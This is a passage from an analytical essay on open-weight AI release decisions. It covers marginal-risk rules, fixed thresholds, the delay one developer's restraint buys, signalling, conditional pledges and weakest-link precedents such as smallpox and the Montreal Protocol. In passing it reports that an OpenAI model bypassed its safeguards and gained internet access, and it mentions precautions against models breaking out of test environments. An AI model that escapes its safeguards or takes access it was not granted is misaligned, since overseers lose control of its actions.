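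Similar scores don't guarantee that two models are substitutes. Wallace and colleagues note that they did not account for differences such as how easy a model is to run. Gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller version needs only 16, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). An attacker who can't afford the hardware for a larger rival may be able to run one of these instead.

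The set of rivals also changed during the assessment. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally performed better. After Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The two releases had lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, even though its capabilities were unchanged.

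In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's approach relied on "a moving target" and on internal rules without outside oversight. OpenAI did ask three outside reviewers to examine its methods, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked most urgent. But the reviewers only advised on the testing, and OpenAI made the release decision.

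Özcan and colleagues also report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests. They present this as a problem of missing standards, but it also supports OpenAI's case, because attackers would soon have had other models about as good if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss.

OpenAI took some precautions with the weights themselves, filtering hazardous biological material out of the training data and using only about half as much of several other biology datasets. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a closed OpenAI model trained on the full biology datasets, they found no sign that halving them had made a substantial difference, so this small sacrifice by OpenAI seems to have achieved little.

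#### Losing users to Chinese models

OpenAI also argued that withholding open models would have political drawbacks. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), it said that the country whose models are most widely adopted shapes the standards that others follow. It hoped that gpt-oss would encourage undecided countries to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the prospect of the world building on AI "created in the United States, based on democratic values". *Open weights and AI for all* doesn't name China, but Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that Chinese firms could dominate if American companies fell behind.

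This is a serious argument about influence, but it has little to do with misuse. If a hospital in Nairobi chooses gpt-oss over a Chinese model, it may get a better product, and the United States may gain influence. But anyone planning an attack can still get the Chinese weights. So the political argument makes restraint harder for OpenAI without making a release any safer.

A Chinese developer can make the same argument about American models. If companies in both countries accept it, each has a reason to keep publishing because the other does, and a fall in marginal risk gives neither a reason to stop.

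### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI has made its safeguards for all its models, including the closed ones, partly dependent on what rivals do. In the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reports that this line drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

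The company attached four conditions. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

The third condition is a marginal-risk test, which OpenAI will find easiest to meet in the situation it wrote the exception for. If attackers can already use a rival's dangerous model, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards adds little to the overall risk. The fourth condition is stricter and prevents OpenAI from simply matching the least cautious developer, at least for models it hosts. It is hard to see how OpenAI could meet this condition for an open-weight model, because users can strip the safeguards from its weights as easily as from the rival's. Read strictly, the exception lets OpenAI loosen the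 safeguards on a hosted model but not publish the weights of a dangerous model.

The exception may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August OpenAI was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI has also shown restraint without waiting for its rivals. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company says it has paused some internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This counts against the idea that competition always makes restraint impossible. It is weaker evidence about restraint to prevent misuse, because many of the precautions OpenAI describes are meant to stop its own models from breaking out of their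 test environments. A rival's release would not make such an accident less harmful, so OpenAI has reason to prevent one whatever its rivals do.

Chinese developers also use comparisons with other companies. Concordia AI wrote the guidelines in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The guidelines recommend the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for models level with the closed frontier, and only lighter measures for those well below it.

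This is a sensible way to direct limited effort towards the most capable releases. But a model's place on the scale can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose that in January an open model matched the best closed models and could give real help with an attack. If closed models improved a great deal by December, an equally capable open model released then would need only the lighter measures. It would be just as useful to an attacker, who can't use the latest closed models without going through their providers' safeguards.

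Tse and colleagues supplement this comparison with proposed red lines at which a developer should suspend or postpone a release, and they recommend stricter thresholds for open models than for hosted ones.

### Small risks that add up

The main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that raises the risk of some attack by 5 per cent over the level left by the previous release. If R is the original risk, the risk after ten releases is

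R × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63R,

which is a total rise of about 63 per cent.

| Number of releases | Increase over the previous level | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 22% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |

A rule that allowed each release to raise the risk by up to 5 per cent would approve every release in the table, even though the risk has more than doubled by the fifteenth. No developer would look reckless, because each could point out that its own model added only a little.

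The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes broad agreement that marginal risk is the right way to judge the risks of openness, but it also warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning in their gpt-oss paper and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether cumulative progress has changed the level at which a release is acceptable. So the people who use marginal risk mostly accept the objection but disagree about what to do instead.

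Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some scores in the gpt-oss tests had margins of error of several percentage points. Test scores don't measure the probability of an attack, but a developer that can't detect a small improvement in capability can't detect the small risk it adds. Ten developers in a row could each correctly report that their model showed no clear improvement over the previous one, even if the tenth model was far more dangerous than the first.

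The total doesn't have to keep rising, because defences can improve between releases. If better screening of DNA orders and faster software repairs cut the remaining risk by 3 per cent after each release, the ten releases would raise the total by about 20 per cent. A cut of just under 5 per cent after each release would cancel the increases entirely. The *International AI Safety Report* makes the same general point about resilience. But a developer can't assume that governments and companies will strengthen their defences in time for its releases, so this reply needs evidence about the particular threat.

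### Why a fixed threshold brings the cost back

Developers could avoid the accumulation by measuring every release against the same limit. If they agreed never to let the risk rise more than 25 per cent above its original level, the fourth release in the table would be acceptable and the fifth would not. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends setting a stable threshold of this kind before measuring marginal risk.

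But suppose the developer of the fifth model respects the limit and a rival publishes an equally capable model. The total still rises to 28 per cent. The careful developer has given up its users and revenue, and the public is no safer than if both had published. A developer can use a fixed threshold to judge when the total has become too high, but doing so doesn't give it control over the total.

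The rules differ most when a rival has already published a comparable model.

| Situation | Marginal-risk rule | Fixed threshold | Fixed threshold with an exception for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold, slightly ahead of existing open models | Release | Release | Release |
| Below the threshold, far ahead of existing open models | Withhold | Release | Release |
| Above the threshold, with no comparable open model | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
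| Above the threshold, with a comparable open model already public | Release | Withhold | May release |

A developer that follows a fixed threshold without exceptions accepts the possible downside in the last row. One that adds an exception avoids that downside, but its threshold lasts only until a rival crosses it. After that, the developer goes back to comparing each release with the one before, and the small increases can add up again.

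Fixed thresholds are also hard to apply, because a developer has to know whether its model has crossed one. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A developer can instead run the same test on two models and compare the results, but Zhang points out that this works only if developers agree on what to compare their models with, which is often difficult.

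Zhang observes that commercial and geopolitical pressures discourage any single developer from holding back. If a company fears losing users and its tests are inconclusive, it has a reason to choose the comparison that makes its release look safest.

The case against unilateral restraint is strongest for a developer whose model is no more useful to attackers than one already public. It doesn't justify the first release of a dangerous capability, because that release has no public substitute. Even in the ten-release example, each release adds some risk, because each model is slightly more useful to attackers than the last. If one developer withholds its model, attackers go without that extra 5 per cent until somebody else supplies it.

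## The view that one developer's restraint still buys time and trust

A developer that withholds its weights can seldom keep a capability from the public permanently, but it may delay its publication. Governments and companies can use that time to repair software, prepare vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders. Supporters of unilateral restraint add that a developer that visibly makes a sacrifice for safety makes its rivals more willing to do the same. The size of both benefits depends heavily on which developer holds back.

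### How much delay one developer buys

Suppose nobody has yet published a model with a certain dangerous capability, and developer i would do so at a constant rate of λᵢ a year. A rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two years if that developer were alone. If the developers act independently, their rates add up, and the expected wait for the first release is

E[T] = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ).

Six developers at 0.5 a year each have a combined rate of 3 a year, so the expected wait is four months. If one withdraws, the combined rate falls to 2.5 and the expected wait rises to 4.8 months, a gain of about 24 days.

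Now suppose one developer has a rate of 2.0 and the other five have rates of 0.2. The combined rate is again 3, so the wait is still four months. If the fast developer withdraws, the rate falls to 1 and the wait rises to twelve months, a gain of eight months. If one of the slow developers withdraws instead, the gain is about nine days.

Restraint therefore matters most when it comes from the leading releaser of open weights, which may not be the developer with the best model. A company that never publishes weights adds no further delay by continuing to withhold them, however good its models are.

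The figure of 24 days is an average that includes many cases in which restraint makes no difference. One of six equal developers would publish first only one time in six. In that case, its restraint delays publication until one of the other five publishes, which takes 4.8 months on average, and a sixth of 4.8 months is 24 days. A company that sets its policy years ahead can therefore expect its restraint to cause a delay of 24 days, but one that has a finished model and sees that no rival has published can expect a delay of nearly five months.

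The gains also grow as more developers withdraw. With six equal developers, the waits are as follows.

| Developers still willing to release | Expected wait | Added by the latest withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 months | – |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 24 days |
| 4 | 6 months | 37 days |
| 3 | 8 months | 2 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 1 | 24 months | 12 months |

As in the assurance game, each developer's restraint is worth more when others hold back too. But on this view, it is worth something even when they don't. The minimum rule doesn't count this value because it leaves out time.

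Most restraint is temporary. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after opening hosted access. A pause usually gains less time than it lasts, because a rival may publish in the meantime. If the fast developer in the example has a model ready and waits 264 days, one of the slow developers has about an even chance of publishing first, and the average gain is about 188 days. An 11-day pause gains nearly 11 days, but defenders can't do much in that time.

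### When rivals react

These figures hold only if rivals release at the same rate whatever the leader does. But the five slow developers may have reached 0.2 a year partly by studying and adapting the leader's published models. If they would manage only 0.1 without that help, the wait after the leader withdraws is two years, and its restraint has lengthened the wait by 20 months instead of eight. If they instead see a gap in the market and double their rates to 0.4, the wait is six months and the leader's restraint has added only two, while tripling their rates would eliminate the delay entirely.

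One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. According to *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), a smaller firm can use distillation to offer similar capabilities at a lower price because it spends less on data. The paper notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Claude is a closed model, so withholding weights doesn't prevent this kind of copying. A leading developer that wants to slow it also has to restrict its hosted service, and will lose customers by doing so.

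DeepSeek's new risk policy ties its releases more directly to its rivals' releases. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek may open a model if its assessed risk is below that of the strongest model in an open-weight reference group. If the risk equals or exceeds that model's but stays below that of a frontier reference group, the release has to meet extra conditions. At the highest risk level, DeepSeek must document a safety margin before it publishes the weights.

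Suppose DeepSeek has a model slightly less risky than Moonshot's next one, and the reference group includes Moonshot's releases. If Moonshot releases its model, DeepSeek can release its own model's weights under the lightest rules. If Moonshot withholds its model, DeepSeek's may be riskier than everything in the reference group and face the extra conditions. Moonshot's restraint would then slow DeepSeek down, or at least give it more to do before a release.

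The evidence that rivals hurry to fill a gap is weaker. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open and closed models as "advancing in a tight loop", and cites an update that brought DeepSeek's open R1 model back near the best closed ones. Racing could produce this pattern, but so could copying, or better chips reaching everyone at about the same time. Still, a developer that releases alone stands to gain more after a leader withdraws, so some hurrying seems likely.

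### Whom the delay affects

Some attackers and defenders don't have to wait for a public release. Commey's paper compares sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, with defenders spread across many organisations. A skilled attacker may steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Defenders with few resources often lack these options.

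In Commey's model, skilled attackers find an adequate substitute for the withheld model at a rate of λS a year, and defenders at a rate of λD. Each rate is the sum of the rates for the separate routes. The baseline values are 0.95 for attackers, an average wait of 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of 1.43 years. Commey then works out how long each group has the capability, giving later years less weight through a discount rate ρ. For a group with substitution rate λ, the result is

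A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

Under restriction, skilled attackers get more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when λS > λD, because A rises with λ. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, skilled attackers get 73 per cent of the discounted time they would have had after an immediate release, and defenders get 67 per cent.

By the same reasoning, the eight-month delay in the earlier example is shorter for skilled attackers who also have private routes, such as theft. If those routes have a combined rate of 1.0 a year, these attackers wait an average of three months when the fast developer is willing to publish and six when it withholds. Its restraint therefore delays them by three months, compared with eight for an amateur who can only wait for a public release. Defenders without private routes also wait eight months longer.

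Even when λS exceeds λD, the developer shouldn't necessarily publish. Casual attackers have hardly any access to substitutes, so a release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Skilled attackers can also gain more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2. After one year, an immediate release has added about 3.7 times as much expected capability for attackers as for defenders. In another example, attackers find substitutes faster than defenders but still gain slightly more from a release, because the model is five times as useful to them.

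#### A head start for defenders

A developer can try to direct the extra time to defenders by giving selected ones the model first and publishing it later. This gives them a real head start only if they put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

P = μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

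In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average to deploy (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months to find a substitute (λS = 4). A one-year window succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. The table compares this with the baseline rates, at which defenders need just under five months and attackers about a year.

| Length of window | Slow defenders, fast attackers | Baseline rates |
|---|---|---|
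| 2 months | 6% | 32% |
| 6 months | 10% | 60% |
| 1 year | 11% | 70% |
| No limit | 11% | 72% |

The slow defenders gain almost nothing from a longer window. If they could deploy in three months instead of two years, their chance of success in a one-year window would rise to 50 per cent. A developer that says its restraint gives defenders more time should therefore be able to say what they will finish in it. The formula may still be too optimistic, because it leaves out leaks from the selected group and protections that don't work.

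#### Four release policies

Commey then compares four policies: controlled access through a provider, a defender-first window followed by public release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy's score adds the benefits of access and subtracts the harm from attacks and the expected loss from being unable to recall a release. Commey calculated the scores for 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, then repeated the calculation with narrower and wider input ranges.

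| Policy | Share of points where it scored best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument, without estimating them from data, and warns that the shares "carry no probability or confidence interpretation". So the first row doesn't mean that open weights with safeguards have a 43.6 per cent chance of being the best policy for a real model. Changing only the ranges, from narrow to wide, raises the share for controlled access from 7.7 per cent to 32.3 per cent. Some winning margins are also very small. The defender-first window scored best at 642 points, but at 118 of them it won by less than 0.01, compared with a median winning margin of 0.227 across all the points.

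In this model, the case for withholding depends more on the amount of casual misuse than on how quickly skilled attackers find substitutes. Controlled access scored best at 2.5 per cent of points in the quarter with the least casual misuse and at 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. Its share fell from 25.3 per cent in the quarter where skilled attackers were slowest to find substitutes to 12.9 per cent in the quarter where they were fastest.

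Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, though both may be waiting for the same rival to publish. The model also includes rivals' releases in a fixed rate, so it can't show whether one developer's restraint makes the others more careful.

### Restraint as a signal

In the earlier assurance game, six developers who would each have restrained if the others did released only because they suspected one another. Each believed there was a 25 per cent chance that any given rival would always release, so it put the chance that all five others would restrain at 24 per cent at most, and it needed that chance to be at least one in three before it would restrain too.

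Suppose one of them now withholds a model that it could have published at a profit. Say that a developer willing to cooperate would do this 80 per cent of the time, and one that always prefers to release would do it 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the others should raise their confidence in this developer from 75 to 92 per cent:

(0.75 × 0.8) / (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92.

Their estimate of the chance that everyone else will hold back rises only to 29 per cent, which is still too low for them to hold back themselves. Once three of the six have sent the same signal, each of those three puts the chance at 36 per cent and the rest put it higher, so all six have a reason to hold back. The first developer's restraint was needed for this result, but it would have looked useless at the time.

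Withholding a model works as a signal because developers that prefer to release rarely do it. If they withheld models 70 per cent of the time, perhaps because they lost little by it or gained good publicity, confidence would rise only from 75 to 77 per cent.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could convince rival states that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. It distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", steps that make a commitment difficult or impossible to break. Withholding weights is at most a costly signal, because the developer can still publish them later. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is closer to a guarantee, because the developer would have to do more training to restore the capability.

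Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a company is withholding weights because it is worried about misuse or because it wants to sell access. The motive is clearer when a developer that normally publishes its models withholds one, and restraint by this kind of developer is also likely to buy the most time.

The best-known recent examples concern the pace of training, not the release of weights. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and committed his company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, without waiting for others to do the same. The Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed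 a slower pace within nine hours. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI's leaders published their own proposals for limits later that day.

Most of what followed required little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that one company's restraint encourages others. An endorsement requires none, and even a delay may help a company that markets itself on safety. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* quotes the analyst Carolina Milanesi, who said that investors in Anthropic's coming share sale were being asked to pay for its "safety credibility". UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay. A broker began recommending the shares the same day,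 so the rise proves little about the delay's effect, but it does not suggest that the announcement hurt the company.

OpenAI's pause in September is somewhat better evidence because, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company says the pause hurt it competitively. But OpenAI paused after one of its models bypassed its safeguards and gained internet access, so it had reasons to stop that were unrelated to reassuring rivals.

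Restraint can also spread for reasons unrelated to signals. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced their recent models' ability to help with cyberattacks, and that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship private. They probably did so because China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. They may instead have followed the example of American companies, which had been restricting their most capable cyber models for months.

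### Promises with conditions

A developer that holds back first risks being the only one to do so. It can reduce this risk by promising to withhold its weights only as long as named rivals withhold theirs. If a rival publishes, the developer can publish too, like the one in the earlier example that watches its rivals, so it loses little by moving first. Announcing the condition also warns rivals that a release would end the developer's restraint.

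*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the stronger claim that a conditional commitment can overcome a prisoner's dilemma while an unconditional one can't. In the earlier sum-rule example, a developer earned 2.5 by releasing while the other five restrained, compared with 2 for joining them. If the five promise restraint unconditionally, the sixth can release and keep the 2.5. If they promise to restrain only while all six do, they will release once the sixth does, leaving it with 0 plus whatever it gained before they reacted. As long as they react quickly, the sixth does better by joining them.

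A developer can threaten to publish its own weights if a rival publishes first. Rivals have good reason to believe this threat, because a second, similar release adds little harm. But the threat deters only a company that would lose something when others publish. If the first release happens anyway, carrying out the threat does nothing to protect the public.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a related arrangement for companies racing to develop AI. Before the race, the companies can agree to act safely, but the commitment stands only if all of them accept it. If a company accepts and then acts unsafely, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down. A company that refuses to commit faces no penalty, so the companies most likely to cause trouble can stay out.

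The details of the condition matter too. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a pause in AI development only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms, as Fortune (2026) reports. It also wanted each lab to be able to verify that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. These conditions protect Anthropic from stopping alone, but they name no companies, so a rival can't tell whether its own agreement would bring about the pause. A developer's promise about weights could be much more specific, naming three rivals, a capability test and an end date. Anyone could then see whether one of the three had published.

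A developer can also choose a condition that ends its restraint too early. Dawn reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened a safety pledge, so that it no longer has to withhold a potentially dangerous model once competitors have nearly caught up. A rival can end that kind of promise without releasing anything, by continuing to improve its models, whereas a promise that lapses only when a rival publishes gives the rival a reason not to publish.

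### Losing the market

The usual objection to going first is that a rival may take the market. The legal site Lawfare argues that a single company would accomplish little by pausing, and quotes Anthropic's view that doing so "would change who the front-runner is". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A careful developer that loses its users also loses money for safety work and some of its influence over later agreements. Its rivals may use the money they gain to release faster, which would shorten the delay the careful developer wanted.

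One reply is that restraint can be partial. A developer can withhold the weights of its most dangerous model while selling access to it and publishing the weights of smaller ones. According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei argues that slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". He was writing about limits on AI systems that improve themselves, but the same reasoning could apply to a short delay in publishing weights.

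Anthropic's history offers some support for this view. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. By June 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI, according to Fortune. But one company's success doesn't show that delays are usually harmless, and Anthropic earns its money from hosted models.

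An open-weight developer may have more to lose, because outside programmers can build on a rival's model and never come back. A short pause limits that risk, and little of it is wasted. In the example with one fast developer, a 42-day pause on a finished model gains about 40 days. A 264-day pause gains only 188 and gives rivals far longer to win over the developer's users.

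## The view that nearly every capable developer must take part or be made to

A pause by one developer protects the public only until another capable developer publishes. People who take the minimum rule literally conclude that an agreement on restraint must include nearly every developer able to build the dangerous model, and that governments will have to compel any that refuse.

### One gap is enough

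Suppose the members of an agreement each leave the public with protection of at least m, while a developer h stays outside and leaves it with pₕ. The shared safety level is then

S = min(m, pₕ).

If pₕ is lower than m, S equals pₕ, and the members can't raise S by taking more care. In the earlier example, an agreement among the other five developers protects the public only until the sixth publishes.

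### Who counts as capable

Only AI companies that can build a model with the capability in question need to be part of the agreement, but that group grows as training gets cheaper.

If the first model cost $100 million to train and the cost of matching it falls threefold a year, a developer can match it for about $11 million after two years. The table compares this rate with a slower and a faster one.

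| Years after the first model | Cost halves each year | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $33 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $25 million | $11 million | $4 million |
| 3 | $12.5 million | $3.7 million | $800,000 |
| 4 | $6.3 million | $1.2 million | $160,000 |

Even at the slowest rate, the cost in the fourth year is a sixteenth of the original. A developer that distils a rival's model may pay less than any of these figures, though it still needs chips and skilled staff.

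Suppose also that the number of capable developers triples each time the cost falls to a third, from three to nine to 27. If each has an independent 95 per cent chance of joining the agreement and keeping to it, the chance that all of them do is 86 per cent at the start, 63 per cent after a year and 25 per cent after two. By then, 24 of the 27 will have had no part in the original negotiations. An agreement therefore has to cover every developer that reaches a given capability, starting before that developer's first release.

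### What a holdout can demand

In the earlier game, a payment of slightly more than 0.5 was enough to make a seventh developer hold back, which was worth 12 in total to the other six. But the seventh can ask for nearly all of that 12, because the others get nothing unless it holds back.

A deal can fail if several holdouts together demand more than the other developers would gain from it. If three developers each lose 0.5 by holding back, payments totalling slightly more than 1.5 would be enough to persuade them. If each demands 5, the total of 15 exceeds the 12 that the six cautious developers stand to gain. A developer that would have held back anyway also has a reason to pretend otherwise, so that it gets paid.

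Bargaining improved coordination in experiments by Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), reported in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*. They point out that it can discipline players who contribute little, but can also discourage effort by making the returns uncertain. But their players bargained over how to divide the group's earnings. Nobody can give a careless developer a smaller share of protection from an epidemic, so AI developers and governments would have to bargain over money or market access instead.

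#### Agreements that start only when enough have joined

A minimum-participation clause keeps an agreement from taking effect until a set number of parties have joined. If the clause requires all six developers, a developer that signs gets 2 if the others sign and 0 if they don't. It no longer risks the −1 from restraining alone, so it doesn't need to be 80 per cent confident in each rival before signing.

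The drawback is that every developer now has a veto, which gives it more bargaining power. Requiring only five of the six removes that veto, but if the sixth publishes, each member loses 1 and gets no protection. Under the sum rule, with b = 3 and c = 1, five members would still gain 1.5 each. A low threshold is therefore much safer for a good like the climate than for a weakest-link good.

The clause also requires only one membership check. A developer that gains the capability a year later isn't counted, so the agreement would need a way to admit it or a rule for what happens if it refuses to join.

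#### Who pays the holdout

Bringing in the last developer is itself a public good, because every member gains no matter who pays for it. The economist Scott Barrett discusses this kind of good in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If the cost is less than the largest benefit that any one country gets, that country would gain even by paying all of it. If the cost is more than that but less than all the countries' combined benefits, they have to coordinate their contributions.

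At a price just above 0.5, any one of the six developers could pay the seventh by itself and still gain. At a price of 6, none would pay alone, but all six would gain if each contributed 1.

Punishing a holdout creates a similar problem, because a government that cuts off trade loses some of its own trade, while countries that take no action share in any extra safety. Barrett's Task Force chapter adds that a threat has to be severe and credible, but that severe punishments are less credible because they hurt the countries imposing them.

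#### When paying the weak link is selfish

A rich player can gain by paying a poor one even if it cares nothing for the poor player's welfare. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, set out a version with two countries that have the same preferences but different wealth. Each wants to spend a fraction a of its wealth on the public good, and the smaller contribution sets the level. If the poor country holds a fraction β of their combined wealth, the rich one gains by giving it money whenever

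β < a / (1 + a).

When a = 1/2, the threshold is one-third. If the rich country has 10 and the poor one has 2, then without aid the poor country contributes 1, so the rich country also contributes 1 and keeps 9. If the rich country gives the poor one 2, both contribute 2 and the rich country keeps 6. With this value of a, a country's welfare in the model rises with the product of what it keeps and the level of the good. The aid raises that product from 9 to 12 for the rich country.

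Cash and help in kind, meaning direct help with the public good, can have different effects. According to Lei and colleagues, *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) showed that cash may leave both countries better off than help in kind when they are equally good at producing the public good. In other versions of the model, the two forms of aid work equally well. Lei and colleagues tested this with 140 students in New Zealand, who played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. The pairs generally provided too little of the good. Cash worked better when the gap in wealth was small, and help in kind worked better when it was large. Rich players who could choose preferred to help in kind, even when this wasn't in their best interest.

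For AI, help in kind might mean paying for outside testing or supplying training data with the dangerous material removed. This has an advantage over cash, which a developer could spend on training its next model. But in weakest-link models, the weak link is a country that wants the public good and can't afford much of it. A developer that publishes weights may have plenty of money and not want to withhold them.

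### Three precedents

Barrett covers "weakest links" and "mutual restraint" in separate chapters of *Why cooperate?*. Restraint on open weights involves both problems, since every capable developer has to refrain from something that may be profitable. None of the three usual precedents fully matches this case.

#### Smallpox

Health workers had to eliminate smallpox in every country to eradicate it. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, writes the condition as

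min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ 1 − 1/R₀,

where each p is the share of a country's population that is immune and R₀ is the number of people one case would infect if nobody were immune. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so every country has to immunise at least 83 per cent of its people. If one country stops at 70 per cent, the disease survives there and can return to the others.

The weakest links in the smallpox campaign were poor countries where the disease was still spreading. Some lacked the means to eliminate it, and others had more urgent problems. In Ethiopia, famine did far more harm than the mild smallpox then circulating, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond*. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, as Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* notes.

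Outside money and expertise helped these countries eliminate the disease. International assistance totaled about $98 million over roughly ten years. Eradication was worth about $150 million a year to the United States alone, so by Barrett's condition the country would have gained even if it had paid for all of that assistance. Yet donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years, and the campaign almost failed. The Task Force chapter attributes this partly to free-riding but more to governments' failure to see how much they would save.

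The affected countries paid about two-thirds of the cost themselves. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, argued that most of them spent little more than they were already spending to control the disease. Better use of existing health workers mattered more than a large increase in funds.

The smallpox precedent is most useful for a small developer or university laboratory that would test its model properly if it could afford to. A sponsor could protect itself by paying for the tests. The precedent is a poor guide to a company whose business depends on publishing weights, because governments in the affected countries generally wanted to get rid of smallpox. Those governments could also stop vaccinating once they had succeeded, whereas developers would have to keep holding back as new developers gained the capability.

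Countries may fail to eradicate a disease even if they all want it gone. As other countries eliminate it, the last country faces less risk of importing cases and has less reason to act. Barrett concludes that some eradication efforts need enforcement as well as coordination. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* likewise distinguishes countries that need assurance that the others will act from a "recalcitrant" last country that needs a reward or a penalty.

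#### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halving their use of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries outside the agreement were the main danger to it, because they could keep using the chemicals and attract factories from countries that had cut back. Developing countries had less to gain from joining, because ozone loss threatened them less and they had other priorities.

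The treaty used penalties and payments to get them to join. Members restricted trade with non-members in the chemicals and in products containing them, and could extend the restrictions to goods made using the chemicals. The treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Amendments in 1990 committed industrial countries to covering developing countries' extra costs, and the fund for this had raised $1.6 billion by the time Barrett wrote his chapter. Once most countries had joined, a country that stayed out stood to lose more in trade than it gained by free-riding.

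In the seven-developer example, a penalty worth more than 0.5 in lost chips, customers or investment would likewise make the seventh developer hold back.

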